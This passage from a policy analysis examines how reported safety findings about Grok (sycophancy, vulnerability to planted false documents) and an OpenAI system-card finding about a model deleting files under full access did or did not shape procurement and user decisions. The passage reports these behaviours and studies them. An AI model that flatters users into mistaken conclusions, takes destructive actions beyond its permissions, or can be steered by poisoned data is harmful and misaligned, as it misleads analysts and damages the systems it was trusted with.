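According to the Journal, GSA officials considered Grok sycophantic and too easy to manipulate or corrupt with faulty data. These would be serious weaknesses in a system that helps analyse intelligence. It might agree with an analyst's mistaken theory instead of correcting it, and an enemy might mislead it by planting false documents.

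GSA may not have had all of these findings when it approved Grok in September, because the Journal described concerns that officials had raised in the months before February. The Pentagon's agreement is a better example of a purchase that went ahead despite known concerns, but the public record doesn't show how much weight its officials gave to another agency's tests, or whether they had run their own.

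GSA did hold back in the summer of 2025, if Wired's account is right, but a public scandal seems to have prompted this rather than a safety evaluation. USAi, GSA's platform for trying out AI models, also opened that August with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta but not xAI. That alone doesn't show that GSA left Grok out for safety reasons.

### What could outweigh the findings

Agencies had little reason to refuse Grok, because it cost 42 cents and they could add it to their options without giving up anything else. GSA presented the September agreement as part of the president's plan to spread AI through the government. If Wired's account of the email is accurate, the White House was also pressuring GSA officials.

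The Pentagon had another reason to want Grok. Anthropic's Claude was then the main advanced model in its classified systems, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use AI for any lawful purpose, and Hegseth said in his January speech that the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars". Axios reported that xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard. That made Grok valuable to the Pentagon even if Claude had done better on every safety test.

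The two sides were also using "safety" in different senses. GSA was reportedly concerned about whether Grok's answers were reliable and hard to manipulate, while Anthropic's limits restricted what the military could do with a working system. A Pentagon official could dislike those limits and still want a model that doesn't flatter its users. But with few suppliers, the official might have to accept one problem to avoid the other.

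Officials could also justify going ahead without ignoring the tests. xAI had attributed the July posts to a cause outside the underlying model, and it could improve Grok between a test and Grok's use. An agency can also add its own safeguards or limit Grok to tasks where sycophancy matters little. The most important missing fact is whether the Pentagon did any of this, because the purchase alone doesn't show how much its staff rely on Grok.

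### Comparing the two cases

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the finding | Anyone who opened the card | Officials, then newspaper readers |
| Decision it could affect | Each user's settings and supervision | Approval, purchase and classified use |
| Main obstacle | Users could choose settings without seeing it | Officials had other aims |
| What remains unknown | How many users read it and restricted access | How officials weighed it and how staff use Grok |

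OpenAI published a useful finding in its system card but didn't tie it to the relevant decision, which Codex users made elsewhere when they selected a permission mode. GSA's officials were much closer to the decision about Grok, but the reported findings still did not keep it out of classified systems.

Better placement could therefore help in the first case. OpenAI could show a random half of users a one-sentence warning about deleted files when they turn on full access, then count how many in each half go back to the sandbox. This test would need few resources and would measure behaviour directly. It would also provide the warning's success rate, which the July reports can't.

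Placement would do less for Grok, because some officials already knew about the problems. A stronger measure would require an agency that buys a system despite a bad result to publish the result, its reasons for buying and any limits on use. Parts of a classified purchase would have to stay secret, but an inspector or a congressional committee could read the full version. The agency might still choose Grok, but it would have to explain how it planned to deal with a system that agrees too easily with its users.
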